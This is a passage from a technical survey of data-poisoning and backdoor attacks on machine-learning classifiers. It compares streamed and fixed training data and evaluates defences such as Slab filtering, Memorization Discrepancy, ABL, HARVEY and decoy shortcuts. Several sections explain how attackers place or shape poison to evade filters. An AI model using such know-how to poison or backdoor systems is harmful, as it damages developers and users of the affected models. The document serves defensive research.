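where $S'$ is the poisoned stream, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $f$ measures the harm done by the final model $\theta_T$. The attacker knows all the clean examples and the learner's update rule, so they can run the entire training process in advance on their own computer. Watching the real model later would tell them nothing new. A plan made before training is therefore as good as one that adapts along the way, and the attacker can choose all the poison at once, just as they would for a dataset.

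These attackers still have one advantage over someone who poisons a shuffled dataset, because they know the order of the examples. Wang and Chaudhuri tested how much this helps on streams of 400 examples, with a linear classifier. An attack designed for fixed datasets, with its poison placed at random positions, did worse than the best attack that took the order into account.

The best positions for poisoned examples depended on the learning rate. When it stayed constant or fell slowly, an attacker interested in the final model did best by placing them near the end of the stream, where fewer clean examples followed to undo the damage. When it fell quickly, the beginning was better because the first few updates were by far the largest. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the model over many updates, so that no single model depends heavily on a few examples, but they did not test this.

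### Is it worth knowing the future?

Fixing the dataset in advance apparently changes little if the attacker plans well. In a small simulation, Zhang and colleagues streamed 500 numbers from two overlapping clusters, centred at −1 and +1, to a learner that tried to find the centres. The attacker altered the numbers to move the learner's estimates towards −3 and +3, and tried to minimise a total that combined the distance from these targets with the size of the changes. This total was 3,643 with no attack, 1,256 for an attacker who knew the whole stream, and 1,265 for one who did not know the future but planned 100 steps ahead using data like those already seen.

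No attacker beat the all-knowing one on any of the ten streams made from real datasets, but the planner matched it on the seven where it could look 80 steps ahead. Planning works here because Zhang and colleagues drew every example from the same distribution, which makes past examples a good guide to future ones. Planning would be harder against a service whose data change over time.

The greedy attacker in the earlier simulation did badly, with a cost of 3,372, hardly better than no attack. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, by contrast, greedy attackers came close to the all-knowing one, probably because they count harm differently. They multiply the harm at the next step by a weight (about 50 in the linear experiments) that reflects how long a change to the model lasts. The attacker in the simulation uses no such weight, so it never accepts a high cost now for a lasting benefit. An attacker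 on a stream therefore has to account for the later effects of its changes, but it can do so without knowing the upcoming data.

*Attacks on Online Learners* also has exact results on how far such an attacker can move the model. The attacker changes only labels, and $C$ is the price they put on doing so, so a low $C$ means a strong attack. For a linear model trained on very large batches, the model eventually settles at a fraction

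$$d = \frac{1}{C+1}$$

of the way from the correct model to the one the attacker wants. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker wants every prediction reversed. As long as $d$ is below one half, the model still classifies everything correctly. Once $d$ passes one half, it gets everything wrong. The change happens at $C = 1$, so a slightly stronger attacker can do vastly more damage.

Small batches make the model more vulnerable. For batches of $P$ examples, with a greedy attacker who applies the same change to a whole batch, the average position is

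$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}$$

With $C = 1$, the model moves 75% of the way when examples arrive singly, 55% in batches of ten, and 50% in very large batches. An attacker who sees one example at a time can fit the change to that example. Large batches no longer protect the model if the attacker can change each example separately. Limiting access does help. If the attacker can reach only a tenth of each large batch and doesn't compensate for the clean part, each change is in effect penalised ten times as heavily.

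Neural networks trained on real images showed the same sudden collapse, though they had no defence and the attacker had unlimited time. With a shuffled dataset, the attacker could not tailor the labels to the current model in this way.

### Testing filters on a stream

Wang and colleagues gave the learner a defence and asked whether the attacker could still succeed. They tested filters that discard suspicious examples before the model learns from them, and the best was the Slab filter. It starts from the average example of each class, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. An example $x$ with label $y$ gets the score

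$$\big| (\mu_+ - \mu_-) \cdot (x - \mu_y) \big|$$

and the filter discards it if the score is above a threshold. The score measures how far the example is from its class average along the line that joins the two averages. That is the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart, so an example may be unusual in other ways and still pass. A simpler filter discards any example whose feature vector is too long, and another discards examples too far from their class average in any direction.

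Wang and colleagues tested the filters with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on breast cancer records, IMDB film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The length filter was weak against an all-knowing attacker. They proved that a simple attack can always bring the model close to any target quickly, because the number of poisoned examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants. For the Slab filter, they found conditions in which no amount of poison can reach the target. These conditions held even when the threshold kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

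Attacks do not automatically transfer between the settings either. Wang and colleagues also adapted an attack from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) for use on streams. On fixed datasets, adding 3% poison had raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and of an IMDB review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite a range of common filters. The attack was ineffective on the streams, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its ignoring the order of the data.

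The more realistic attacker could insert poison at random positions making up 10% of the stream. The Slab filter was again the most effective on all four datasets. The best thresholds usually kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, since stricter ones also removed data the model needed. But the results depended heavily on the task. On the breast cancer records, which have only nine features, clean examples soon undid the poison's effect. On the film reviews, with weak filters, the attacker could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples.

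Wang and colleagues explain the difference with two artificial tasks, in which the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and the learner uses only the length filter. In the easy task, each input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Every clean example contains all the information needed to learn the task, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the hard task, each clean example contains just one of 10,000 separate features, and the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. A given feature appears in about one in 10,000 clean examples. Between appearances, the attacker can add about 1,000 poisoned examples, each of which can push the model slightly towards the wrong answer on every feature at once.

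*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to make accurate predictions, it can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a fixed dataset of $N$, up to a constant factor. In a dataset of 50,000, that is roughly 100 poisoned examples for a task that needs 500 clean ones, but only about ten for a task that needs 5,000. The conjecture has been proved in several cases, but not in general.

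### The cost of losing a clean reference

In the stream experiments, the model started with all its parameters at zero, so it had no burn-in phase. Wang and colleagues calculated the filters' class averages from clean data that the attacker could not change, which in a sense gave the filters a burn-in phase. A developer with only a poisoned dataset would have to calculate those averages from the poisoned data.

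*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) measured how much a defence on a fixed dataset weakens when its filters rely on poisoned data. The researchers combined the Slab filter with one that limits the distance from the class average, and trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker could add poison equal to 30% of the clean data. When the filters used the true class averages, none of the attacks raised the error rate above 4%. When the filters used averages calculated from the poisoned data, the error rate reached 40%, because the attacker could shift the averages and make bad examples look normal. With 5% poison or less, the researchers could still guarantee that the damage was limited.

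But a clean reference isn't always enough. On the IMDB reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23% even when the filters used the true averages. The reviews have so many irrelevant features that an attacker can hide harmful examples among ordinary ones.

The same problem affects defences that depend on the model's own predictions. Collinge and colleagues also tested a rule that rejects an example if the current model gives its label a probability below 0.1. The rule completely stopped an attack that had raised the rate of confusion between sixes and nines from 12% to 25%. But Collinge and colleagues assume the model is already fairly stable. An untrained network with ten classes gives each label a probability of about 0.1, so at the start of training from scratch the rule would reject good and bad examples more or less at random.

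### Cases in between

Many real systems combine features of streams and fixed datasets. A company might collect data continuously but retrain its model once a month. During each training run, the attacker can no longer change the poison, and the developer can shuffle, repeat and inspect the data. Between runs, the attacker can study the released model and prepare better poison, so they can still adapt, but more slowly than on a pure stream. If the company retrains on everything it has ever collected, each new model is trained on the old poison until somebody removes it. The defender can compare the new model with last month's, but last month's model may have learned from earlier poison.

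Fine-tuning on collected user feedback is closer to learning from a stream in one respect, because the model was already competent before the feedback arrived. If the developer trusts the original training, the original model can serve as a clean checkpoint. But the feedback itself is a fixed dataset, so the developer can go through it several times. *Attacks on Online Learners* tests the streamed version of this case. Its larger networks were pretrained on ImageNet and only their last layer kept learning from the stream, but their accuracy still collapsed.

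Timestamps let the defender recover some of the information about arrival order that shuffling removes. If a developer knows when each example arrived, they can train first on older data and then check whether newer data change the model in unusual ways. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* uses time to limit what an attacker can do, and includes a benchmark that simulates continuous collection with periodic updates. The timestamps have to be trustworthy, because an attacker who can backdate poisoned examples can place them in the data the defender regards as safe.

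### Which setting is harder, and for whom?

A fixed dataset suits an attacker who has access only once, because they don't need to know anything about the current model and the developer trains on the poisoned data repeatedly. An attacker who can see the model and keep sending data is better off with a stream, particularly if they want to cause sudden damage or make the model fail at a certain time.

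Two results from CIFAR-10, both with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, show how much early access can matter. Fowl and colleagues poisoned the whole dataset without seeing the victim's model and reduced accuracy to about 6%. Pang and colleagues saw the model at every step but began only after the burn-in phase, and their best attack that didn't tamper with the learner's momentum reduced accuracy to 76.05%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Pang and colleagues had to keep accuracy up during the quiet phase and Fowl and colleagues did not. Still, seeing the model at every step doesn't guarantee more damage than poisoning the data from the start.

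A stream is easier to defend when the defender has a trustworthy burn-in phase and can react quickly. A fixed dataset is easier to defend when the defender has a trusted set, or when the poison is rare enough that the rest of the data still shows what is normal. Without either, the defender has no reliable standard for judging the data, however often they inspect it and retrain.

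## Why does comparing with an earlier checkpoint break down when training starts from scratch?

Memorization Discrepancy measures how much a model's prediction for an image has changed since an earlier checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues could treat a large change as a sign of poison because their stream met several conditions. The checkpoint came from a clean burn-in phase, training had already stabilised, and neither model had trained on the incoming images. The attacker tailored the poison to the current model, and the defender had clean data for setting the threshold. Training from scratch on a poisoned dataset undermines all of these conditions, though some matter more than others.

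### A worked example

With two classes, the score depends on only two numbers. If the old checkpoint gives a class the probability $a$ and the current model gives it $b$, the KL divergence from the old output to the new one is

$$a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Training | Image | Old checkpoint | Current model | Score |
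|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | Clean | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Stream | Poisoned | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Fixed dataset | Backdoor, learned early | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Fixed dataset | Clean but hard | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

On the stream, the attacker has altered a picture of a frog so that the current model gives "truck" a probability of 0.85, while the earlier checkpoint gives it 0.35. A threshold of 0.5, close to the value Zhu and colleagues started with on CIFAR-10, separates this picture from the clean one.

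On the fixed dataset, the backdoor image carries a patch and the attacker's label. The model learned to associate the patch with that label before the developer saved the checkpoint, so its prediction for the image hardly changes afterwards. The clean image is hard to classify, perhaps a frog half hidden by leaves, and the model gets it right only late in training. The same threshold now flags the frog and misses the backdoor image. Discrepancy-aware correction would then adjust the frog's pixels and leave the patch unchanged.

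The direction of the divergence makes no difference here. Zhu and colleagues put the old output first in their definition and the current output first in their algorithm. With the current output first, the four scores are 0.03, 0.53, 0.01 and 0.55.

On a fixed dataset, the score is high for whatever the model learned between the two checkpoints, which can include a lot of clean data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned image networks and compared their predictions with the training labels at several checkpoints. On clean CIFAR-100, the model's predictions differed from 8.8% of the labels after two epochs and from none after 40, so its predictions for those clean images changed between the two checkpoints. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, and a network starting from random parameters would probably make many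 more mistakes after two epochs.

Treating low scores as suspicious instead would not solve the problem, because easy clean images also have low scores.

### Is the earlier checkpoint clean?

If an attacker has poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and the developer trains on shuffled batches of 100, the chance that even the first batch contains no poisoned images is about one in 38,000. By the end of the first epoch, the model has trained on all 5,000 poisoned images.

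Only the randomly initialised model is certain to be free of poison, and it is useless as a reference because it gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1 for any image. The score then measures only how confident the current model is. If the current model gives one class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, the score is 3.82. If it gives that class 0.60, the score is 0.55. A backdoor image would have a high score, but so would every clean image that the model classifies confidently.

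A contaminated checkpoint is a bigger problem the faster the model learns the poison, and models learn most backdoors quickly. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that, for six of nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the average loss on backdoor examples was almost zero after two epochs. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports that models also do not easily forget a poisoned example once they have memorised it. A checkpoint from epoch 20 would therefore usually give much the same answer as the final model, like the 0.97 and 0.99 in the example.

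Models learn some other kinds of bad data more slowly, so an early checkpoint can be useful even though it comes from a contaminated run. The clearest evidence concerns ordinary labelling mistakes. In one test by Li and colleagues, human annotators had mislabelled 39.4% of a sample of CIFAR-10 images. The model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels after two epochs, but from only 0.6% after 40. It had learned what most pictures of a class have in common before it fitted the mistakes. For a cat labelled "dog", the prediction would typically move from cat to dog, so Memorization Discrepancy should be large.

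This means the checkpoint does not have to be clean, as long as the model has not yet learned the poison. But Li and colleagues studied pretrained models, and most of the wrong labels in their data were not chosen to do harm. An attacker has good reason to choose poison that the model learns quickly if that helps the poison get past the defence.

Deliberate poison can also take many epochs to work. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack on models that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The attacker adds a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from one the model will classify correctly to one the attacker wants it to misclassify. In one run, the model began to classify the first image correctly after ten epochs, but assigned the attacker's class to the last image only around epoch 80. A checkpoint from epoch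 40 would still classify that last image differently from the final model.

Unlearnable examples, which are pictures altered so that models trained on them perform badly, may show the same delay. On a toy classification task, *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) found that the model first moved towards a good solution and then gradually away from it, so an early checkpoint might be fairly healthy. However, a result on a toy task is far from a working defence, and the developer would have to know in advance which kind of poison to expect.

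### Has the checkpoint already trained on the image?

On a stream, the defence scores an image before either model has trained on it, so the score measures how the two models react to something new. On a fixed dataset, if a developer compares the models from epochs 20 and 40, they have already trained on the image 20 and 40 times, so the score partly reflects how well each has memorised it.

As a model memorises its training data, its output moves towards the given label whether that label is right or wrong. Two late checkpoints can therefore agree almost perfectly about a poisoned image, which hides the evidence of poisoning. In the two-class case, once the old checkpoint gives the label a probability of 0.99, the score is only 0.04 even if the current model has reached 0.9999.

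Once a model has fitted the wrong labels, its loss can become much less useful for finding them. The final models of Li and colleagues had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, the loss ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern of each example's gradient, with its overall size divided out, still ranked the pair correctly about 95% of the time, so the final model still held information that the loss mostly no longer revealed. Memorization Discrepancy also relies on outputs, so comparing two late checkpoints would probably reveal little.

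A developer could train on half of the dataset and score the other half, so that no model scores an image it was trained on. This would help against poison that the model has to memorise one image at a time, but it would do little against a backdoor, because the training half would contain other images with the same patch.

### Is the poison shaped to the current model?

Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker's alteration affects two versions of the model differently. Where $x$ is the original image and $\hat{x}$ is the version poisoned against the current model $\theta^t$, they write this as

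$$\mathbb{D}\big(f(\hat{x};\theta^t), f(x;\theta^t)\big) \neq \mathbb{D}\big(f(\hat{x};\theta^{t-k}), f(x;\theta^{t-k})\big)$$

The left side is how much the alteration changes the current model's output, and the right side is how much it changes the old checkpoint's. The formula means only that the two differ, but for the defence to work, the difference must also give poison a higher score than clean images. On the stream, Zhu and colleagues found that the alteration had a smaller effect on the old checkpoint, which is consistent with an attacker having optimised it for the current model.

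An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset cannot watch the learner and adapt. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calls this kind of attack static. For example, Fowl and colleagues made their poison with a single cleanly trained network, and it reduced the accuracy of five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 to between 6% and 11%.

Poison that works on so many networks is not tied to one moment in the victim's training. The victim also never passes through the state for which the attacker made the poison, because the attacker's network learned from clean pictures. Both of the victim's checkpoints come from a run that learned what frogs look like from the altered pictures. The alteration might affect the later checkpoint more or less than the earlier one, and Zhu and colleagues' assumption does not settle which.

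A BadNets patch is designed without reference to any particular model. It has no meaningful effect on a network at the start of training, and its effect grows during the short period in which the network learns to associate it with the attacker's class. The inequality would hold between a checkpoint from before this period and one from after it, but its two sides would be almost equal for two later checkpoints.

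### Can the defender set the threshold on clean data?

During a burn-in phase, the developer can measure how high clean images score and use those scores to set the threshold. With a poisoned dataset, they would first have to find some clean images, which is hard. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick clean images out of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. When the attacker had altered the images slightly and left the labels alone, people did about as well as random selection.

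Small mistakes in choosing clean images can make some defences fail. One detector that Zeng and colleagues tested caught 99.95% of BadNets images when given 100 clean images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. They then built an automatic method for finding clean images that made no mistakes in a wide range of tests, so the problem may be solvable for known attacks.

Memorization Discrepancy might be less fragile than that detector, because it needs clean data only to establish a normal score. In the stream experiments with a ResNet, clean images scored 0.47 on average and poisoned ones 1.58 when the checkpoint was 20 epochs old. If a tenth of the images used to set the threshold were poisoned, their average score would rise only to 0.58. A slightly high threshold is a much smaller problem than poison that scores lower than clean data, which no threshold can fix.

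The schedule for raising the threshold would also need replacing. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used $0.5 + 0.02m$ for batch number $m$, which suited the few batches in their attack. Training from scratch reaches 1,000 batches after two epochs, when the threshold would be 20.5, above every average score in their comparison of three networks. After 40 epochs it would be 400.5, and the defence would have almost no effect.

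The developer could fit a different schedule to a trusted set, but would have to include that set in the training data. If they kept it separate, they would be comparing scores for images the model had never trained on with scores for images it had trained on dozens of times.

### Is training already stable?

Zhu and colleagues found that the relation between discrepancy and loss was inconsistent before epoch 5, which they attributed to unstable optimisation. Other research supports the idea that training is less stable at the start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two identical copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the same batches in the same order. When they changed a single parameter in one copy at the start, the two networks ended up substantially different. The same change had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training.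 Pretrained networks were far more stable than networks that started from random parameters, which is another reason to be cautious about applying Li and colleagues' label results to training from scratch.

*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly a small training step on one image would change the model's output for every other image. This pattern of influence changed rapidly early in training and much less later. The turning point came after 100 to 500 updates for a ResNet-20 and about 2,500 for a VGG-16. With batches of 100 images, 2,500 updates would be five epochs. That is close to where Zhu and colleagues' relation settled, but they used a different network and the match may be a coincidence.

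If predictions for all images are changing quickly, a large change in one image's prediction is weak evidence that the image is poisoned. But instability alone may not ruin the comparison. In another test, Zhu and colleagues used a checkpoint from epoch 1, well inside the unstable period, as the reference, and poisoned images still had a clearly different average score from clean ones. That checkpoint came from a clean run, which suggests that contamination of the reference checkpoint is a more serious problem than instability.

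A developer who trains from scratch could wait until epoch 5 to save the reference checkpoint, but by then the models in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* had already learned most of the backdoors. An earlier checkpoint might be less affected by the poison, but it would also be a less reliable reference for clean images.

### The nearest experiments

Two experiments by Zhu and colleagues resemble poisoning a fixed dataset, but neither tests the method in that setting. In one, the attacker made the poison with an older model instead of the current one, just as someone who poisons a fixed dataset has to use a substitute for the victim. The substitutes were earlier versions of the victim itself, from the same clean burn-in phase. The victim was still a competent model when the attack started, and the defence still had a clean checkpoint. For one run, the attacker used the model from epoch 20, which was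 also the reference checkpoint in the main CIFAR-10 experiments. Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell how this affected the discrepancy scores.

In the other experiment, which is in the appendix, Zhu and colleagues generated poisoned images with an attack that Fowl and colleagues had designed for fixed datasets. They then calculated Memorization Discrepancy with many pairs of checkpoints. The scores of clean and poisoned images generally moved further apart as the interval between checkpoints grew, as they had for accumulative poison. This is evidence that the measure doesn't depend on one particular way of making poison.

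However, Zhu and colleagues used the original attack's method of making the poison without then training a network from scratch, as that attack does. They applied the poison to a model that had already trained on clean data for up to 40 epochs, and compared that model with its own clean checkpoints. To test training from scratch, they would have needed to train a new network on a partly poisoned dataset and score the dataset's images at checkpoints from that run.

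As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this, so the gap that Zhu and colleagues acknowledged in their method is still a predicted failure rather than a measured one. The prediction is strongest for backdoors that the model learns within a few epochs, because experiments have measured how fast the model learns them and only the resulting scores are inferred. It is weaker for availability poisoning and for poison that the model learns late, where the measure might work.

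Some defences for fixed datasets make a similar comparison without needing a checkpoint from before the poison arrived. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares the outputs of the infected model with those of a purified version, and treats the images on which the two models agree most as clean. BaDLoss, the method in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), compares how the loss on each example changes during training with how it changes on a few examples known to be clean.

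## How do defences read the training run when the dataset is fixed?

Models learn most backdoors within a few epochs, so comparing a model with its own earlier checkpoint works badly on a poisoned dataset. Several defences for fixed datasets instead look for examples that the model learns unusually fast. Others compare the gradients of examples in the same class and remove those with no close neighbours. Neither approach needs a clean burn-in phase, but each depends on an assumption about how poison affects training.

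### Finding poison by its early loss

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* introduced a defence of the same name (ABL) that lets the model learn the backdoor and then removes it. ABL relies on two assumptions instead of a clean burn-in phase. The first is that the model learns to connect a trigger with the attacker's class faster than it learns what frogs or trucks look like. The second is that all the poisoned examples target a single class, so a small sample of them is enough to break the connection between trigger and class.

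A simpler defence would be to train for about five epochs and delete the images with the lowest loss. However, some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the developer waits for 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. ABL therefore changes the loss during the first 20 epochs to hold clean images back:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{early}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell\,\big]$$

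Here $\ell$ is the loss on one image, and $\gamma$ is a threshold of 0.5. The learner lowers an image's loss as usual while it is above 0.5. Once the loss falls below 0.5, the sign flips and the learner raises it. Clean images therefore stay near a loss of 0.5, where the model gives the label a probability of about 0.61. The same rule applies to backdoor images, but their loss drops so quickly that it ends up well below the threshold anyway.

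After 20 epochs, the developer sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. When BadNets poison made up 10% of the dataset, all 500 were poisoned. When the model was trained with the ordinary loss instead, only 26% of the images set aside were poisoned.

This still leaves about 4,500 poisoned images in the dataset. When the researchers retrained a model from scratch without the 500, the attack success rate was still 100%. ABL instead uses the 500 images to make the model forget the backdoor. The model first trains on the full dataset for another 60 epochs in the ordinary way. For the last 20 epochs, at a very low learning rate, the loss becomes

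$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{late}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}_c}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}_b}[\ell]$$

where $\hat{D}_b$ is the isolated set and $\hat{D}_c$ is the rest of the data. Because of the minus sign, the learner raises the loss on the isolated images. They share their trigger and label with the poison still in the dataset, so weakening the connection for 500 images weakens it for all of them. The researchers also tried ten other ways of using the isolated set, such as shuffling its labels or retraining without it, and the attack success rate never fell below 99.9%.

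Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the data, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%. The reduced rates ranged from almost zero to 29.81%, with the highest for an attack whose trigger is a mixture of ordinary image features. When half the dataset was poisoned, ABL still reduced the success rate of BadNets to 4.98%, but the rate was 27.28% for Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture.

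Average accuracy on clean images was 84.76% with the defence and 83.55% without it. Some of that gain may come from the random crops and flips, which the researchers used only in the defended runs.

### When the fastest examples are clean

ABL always unlearns the examples with the lowest loss, whether or not they are poisoned. *BackdoorBench* tested it against a clean-label backdoor on CIFAR-10. With 10% poison, all 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned, but with 5% they were all clean, so unlearning them could not remove the backdoor. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* had reported complete success against a clean-label attack of the same type with only 1% poison, so the outcome seems to depend on details such as the network and the strength of the attack.

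A dataset with no poison in it causes a similar problem. The developer doesn't know that it is clean, so the defence unlearns 500 good images. In the original tests, accuracy fell only from 89.12% to 88.41%. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, found a drop from 91.19% to 70.35% with the same type of network. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the larger drop makes ABL a risky default for datasets that are probably clean.

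Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, argue that separating the data by loss only once is too crude, partly because some classes have a higher average loss than others. They use ABL's early loss only to get started. The 1% of images with the lowest loss become the suspect set $P$, and the 20% with the highest loss become the clean set. They then look inside the network for channels, groups of units that each respond to a particular visual pattern, that react unusually strongly to the suspects. The score for channel $i$ is

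$$d_i = \max_{x \in P} f_i(x) - (\mu_i + 3\sigma_i)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the channel's response to image $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses to the clean set. For every image in the dataset, the method adds up the responses of the highest-scoring channels and uses the totals to divide the images into two groups. Images in the clean group join the clean set, and the process repeats for eight rounds. Each round gives a better estimate of what a normal response looks like.

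On CIFAR-10, this method found 99.95% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of the clean ones. But the suspect set never changes, so the method still needs early loss to find at least some of the poison. If all the suspects were clean, as in the *BackdoorBench* test, the method would presumably look for the wrong channels.

### Strengthening the backdoor to find it

Other defences tried to collect clean images instead, by training a model that learns them well. One of them, DBD, first trains the network without labels for 1,000 epochs and then trains only its last layer with labels. The model then learns clean images faster than poisoned ones, so the poisoned images have higher loss. Whether poisoned images have higher or lower loss than clean ones therefore depends on how the model is trained.

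Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that recognising poison is easier than recognising clean images. Their method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a model to be as strongly backdoored as possible and uses it as a detector:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model for 20 epochs and takes the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. If an attacker has poisoned 10% of the images and they all fall in this half, the share of poison doubles to 20%.
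2. The developer starts a new model from random parameters and trains it on this half for ten epochs. For one further epoch, the model unlearns images from the other half that it classifies correctly.
3. This model then scores the whole dataset. An image becomes a suspect if the model gives its label a probability above one half.
4. The half of the suspects with the lowest loss becomes the training data for the next round, along with a few images from every class. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model has gone through 20 rounds.
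5. By now the model favours the attacker's class so strongly that clean images of that class look suspicious too. The developer scores the suspects again with the model from the first round, and returns those with a high loss to the clean data.
6. The developer discards the remaining suspects and trains the final model on the rest.

To score images, Zhao and Wressnegger recommend the loss $C(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the given label and $C$ is a constant. This loss always lies between 0 and $C$, so the midpoint is a natural threshold. They found it better than the ordinary loss, $-\ln p$, but both losses fall as $p$ rises, so they rank the images in the same order and only the position of the threshold differs. In their comparison, they set the threshold for the ordinary loss at 5, which flagged any image whose label had a probability above 0.7%. That probably explains why they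 discarded too many clean images and accuracy fell, for example from 93.34% to 89.85% against BadNets.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, HARVEY reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.99% to 0.85%, while accuracy fell from 93.73% to 93.56%. In the same tests, ABL reduced the average success rate to 11.23% and accuracy to 88.49%. The comparison favoured ABL, because Zhao and Wressnegger tried several values of $\gamma$ and reported the best result. A developer couldn't choose $\gamma$ this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

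HARVEY removes nearly all the poisoned images by discarding some clean ones with them. Against BadNets it removed all 5,000 poisoned images and roughly 4,000 clean ones. Losing the clean images did little harm on CIFAR-10, but it could matter more in a dataset with few examples of some classes. On clean CIFAR-10 data, accuracy was 93.79% with HARVEY and 93.87% without it. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

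HARVEY still depends on learning speed, but less strictly than ABL. Poisoned examples only have to be common enough in the lower half of losses for the new model to start learning the backdoor, whereas ABL relies on them making up the lowest 1%.

### A decoy for the backdoor

Zhu, Wang and colleagues leave the images unsorted and add a small second network, the shortcut, which runs alongside the main one from the input image to the final classifying layer. A shortcut of two or three simple blocks can learn a trigger quickly but has trouble learning to recognise an object such as a frog. After training, the developer deletes the shortcut, which ideally removes the backdoor too.

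In their measurements, the shortcut took over quickly. At the start of training, poisoned images produced gradients of about the same size at the outputs of the two networks. Within six epochs, the shortcut's gradient was over 20 times as large as the other network's for BadNets and over 1,000 times as large for two clean-label attacks. For clean images, the ratio stayed near one.

This advantage doesn't last, because the main network eventually learns the backdoor as well. To prevent that, the method controls how much each network contributes to the combined prediction:

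$$P(x) = w_o P_o(x) + w_h P_h(x), \qquad w_o = \frac{E_o}{E_o + E_h}, \qquad w_h = \frac{E_h}{E_o + E_h}$$

The subscript $o$ stands for the original network and $h$ for the shortcut. $E$ is the entropy of a network's prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when all the probability is on one class. The less certain network gets more weight. The shortcut also learns some easy clean images early on, and this weighting gives the original network a chance to learn them too. With equal, fixed weights, accuracy against BadNets was 82.22%, compared with about 90% for the full method.

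The weighting also exposes the main network to poison, so four extra loss terms encourage the two networks to use different features and make different predictions for the same image. They also keep the shortcut moving in the same direction as in the previous epoch. When the shortcut assigns a poisoned image to the attacker's class, the main network has to favour another class. It eventually becomes so confident of that class that nearly all the weight moves to the shortcut. The combined prediction then matches the attacker's label, although the main network hasn't learned it.

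The main network's answer may still be wrong. In one example that Zhu, Wang and colleagues examined, it confidently assigned a poisoned image to a class that was neither the attacker's nor the correct one. A low attack success rate, which measures only how often the attacker gets the class they wanted, therefore doesn't show that the model classifies images with triggers correctly.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared their method with several others on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. The table gives attack success rates for six of their ten attacks, with averages over all ten.

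| Attack | No defence | ABL | Progressive isolation | Decoy shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 100.00 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 95.84 | 19.93 | 2.80 | 1.86 |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 95.18 | 94.21 | 8.03 | 0.76 |
| SIG (clean-label, wave pattern) | 64.79 | 5.61 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 99.36 | 41.73 | 16.29 | 0.27 |
| PCBA (clean-label) | 99.90 | 62.45 | 14.52 | 0.00 |
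| Average of ten attacks | 94.54 | 28.22 | 5.31 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 94.50 | 83.65 | 91.25 | 93.44 |

The decoy has the lowest average, and the older methods do much worse against several attacks than you would expect from their own papers. HARVEY wasn't part of this comparison, so these results don't show which of the two newest methods is better. Of those two, the decoy adds proportionally less to ordinary training time. In one test it took 1,332 seconds, compared with 1,052 for training without a defence.

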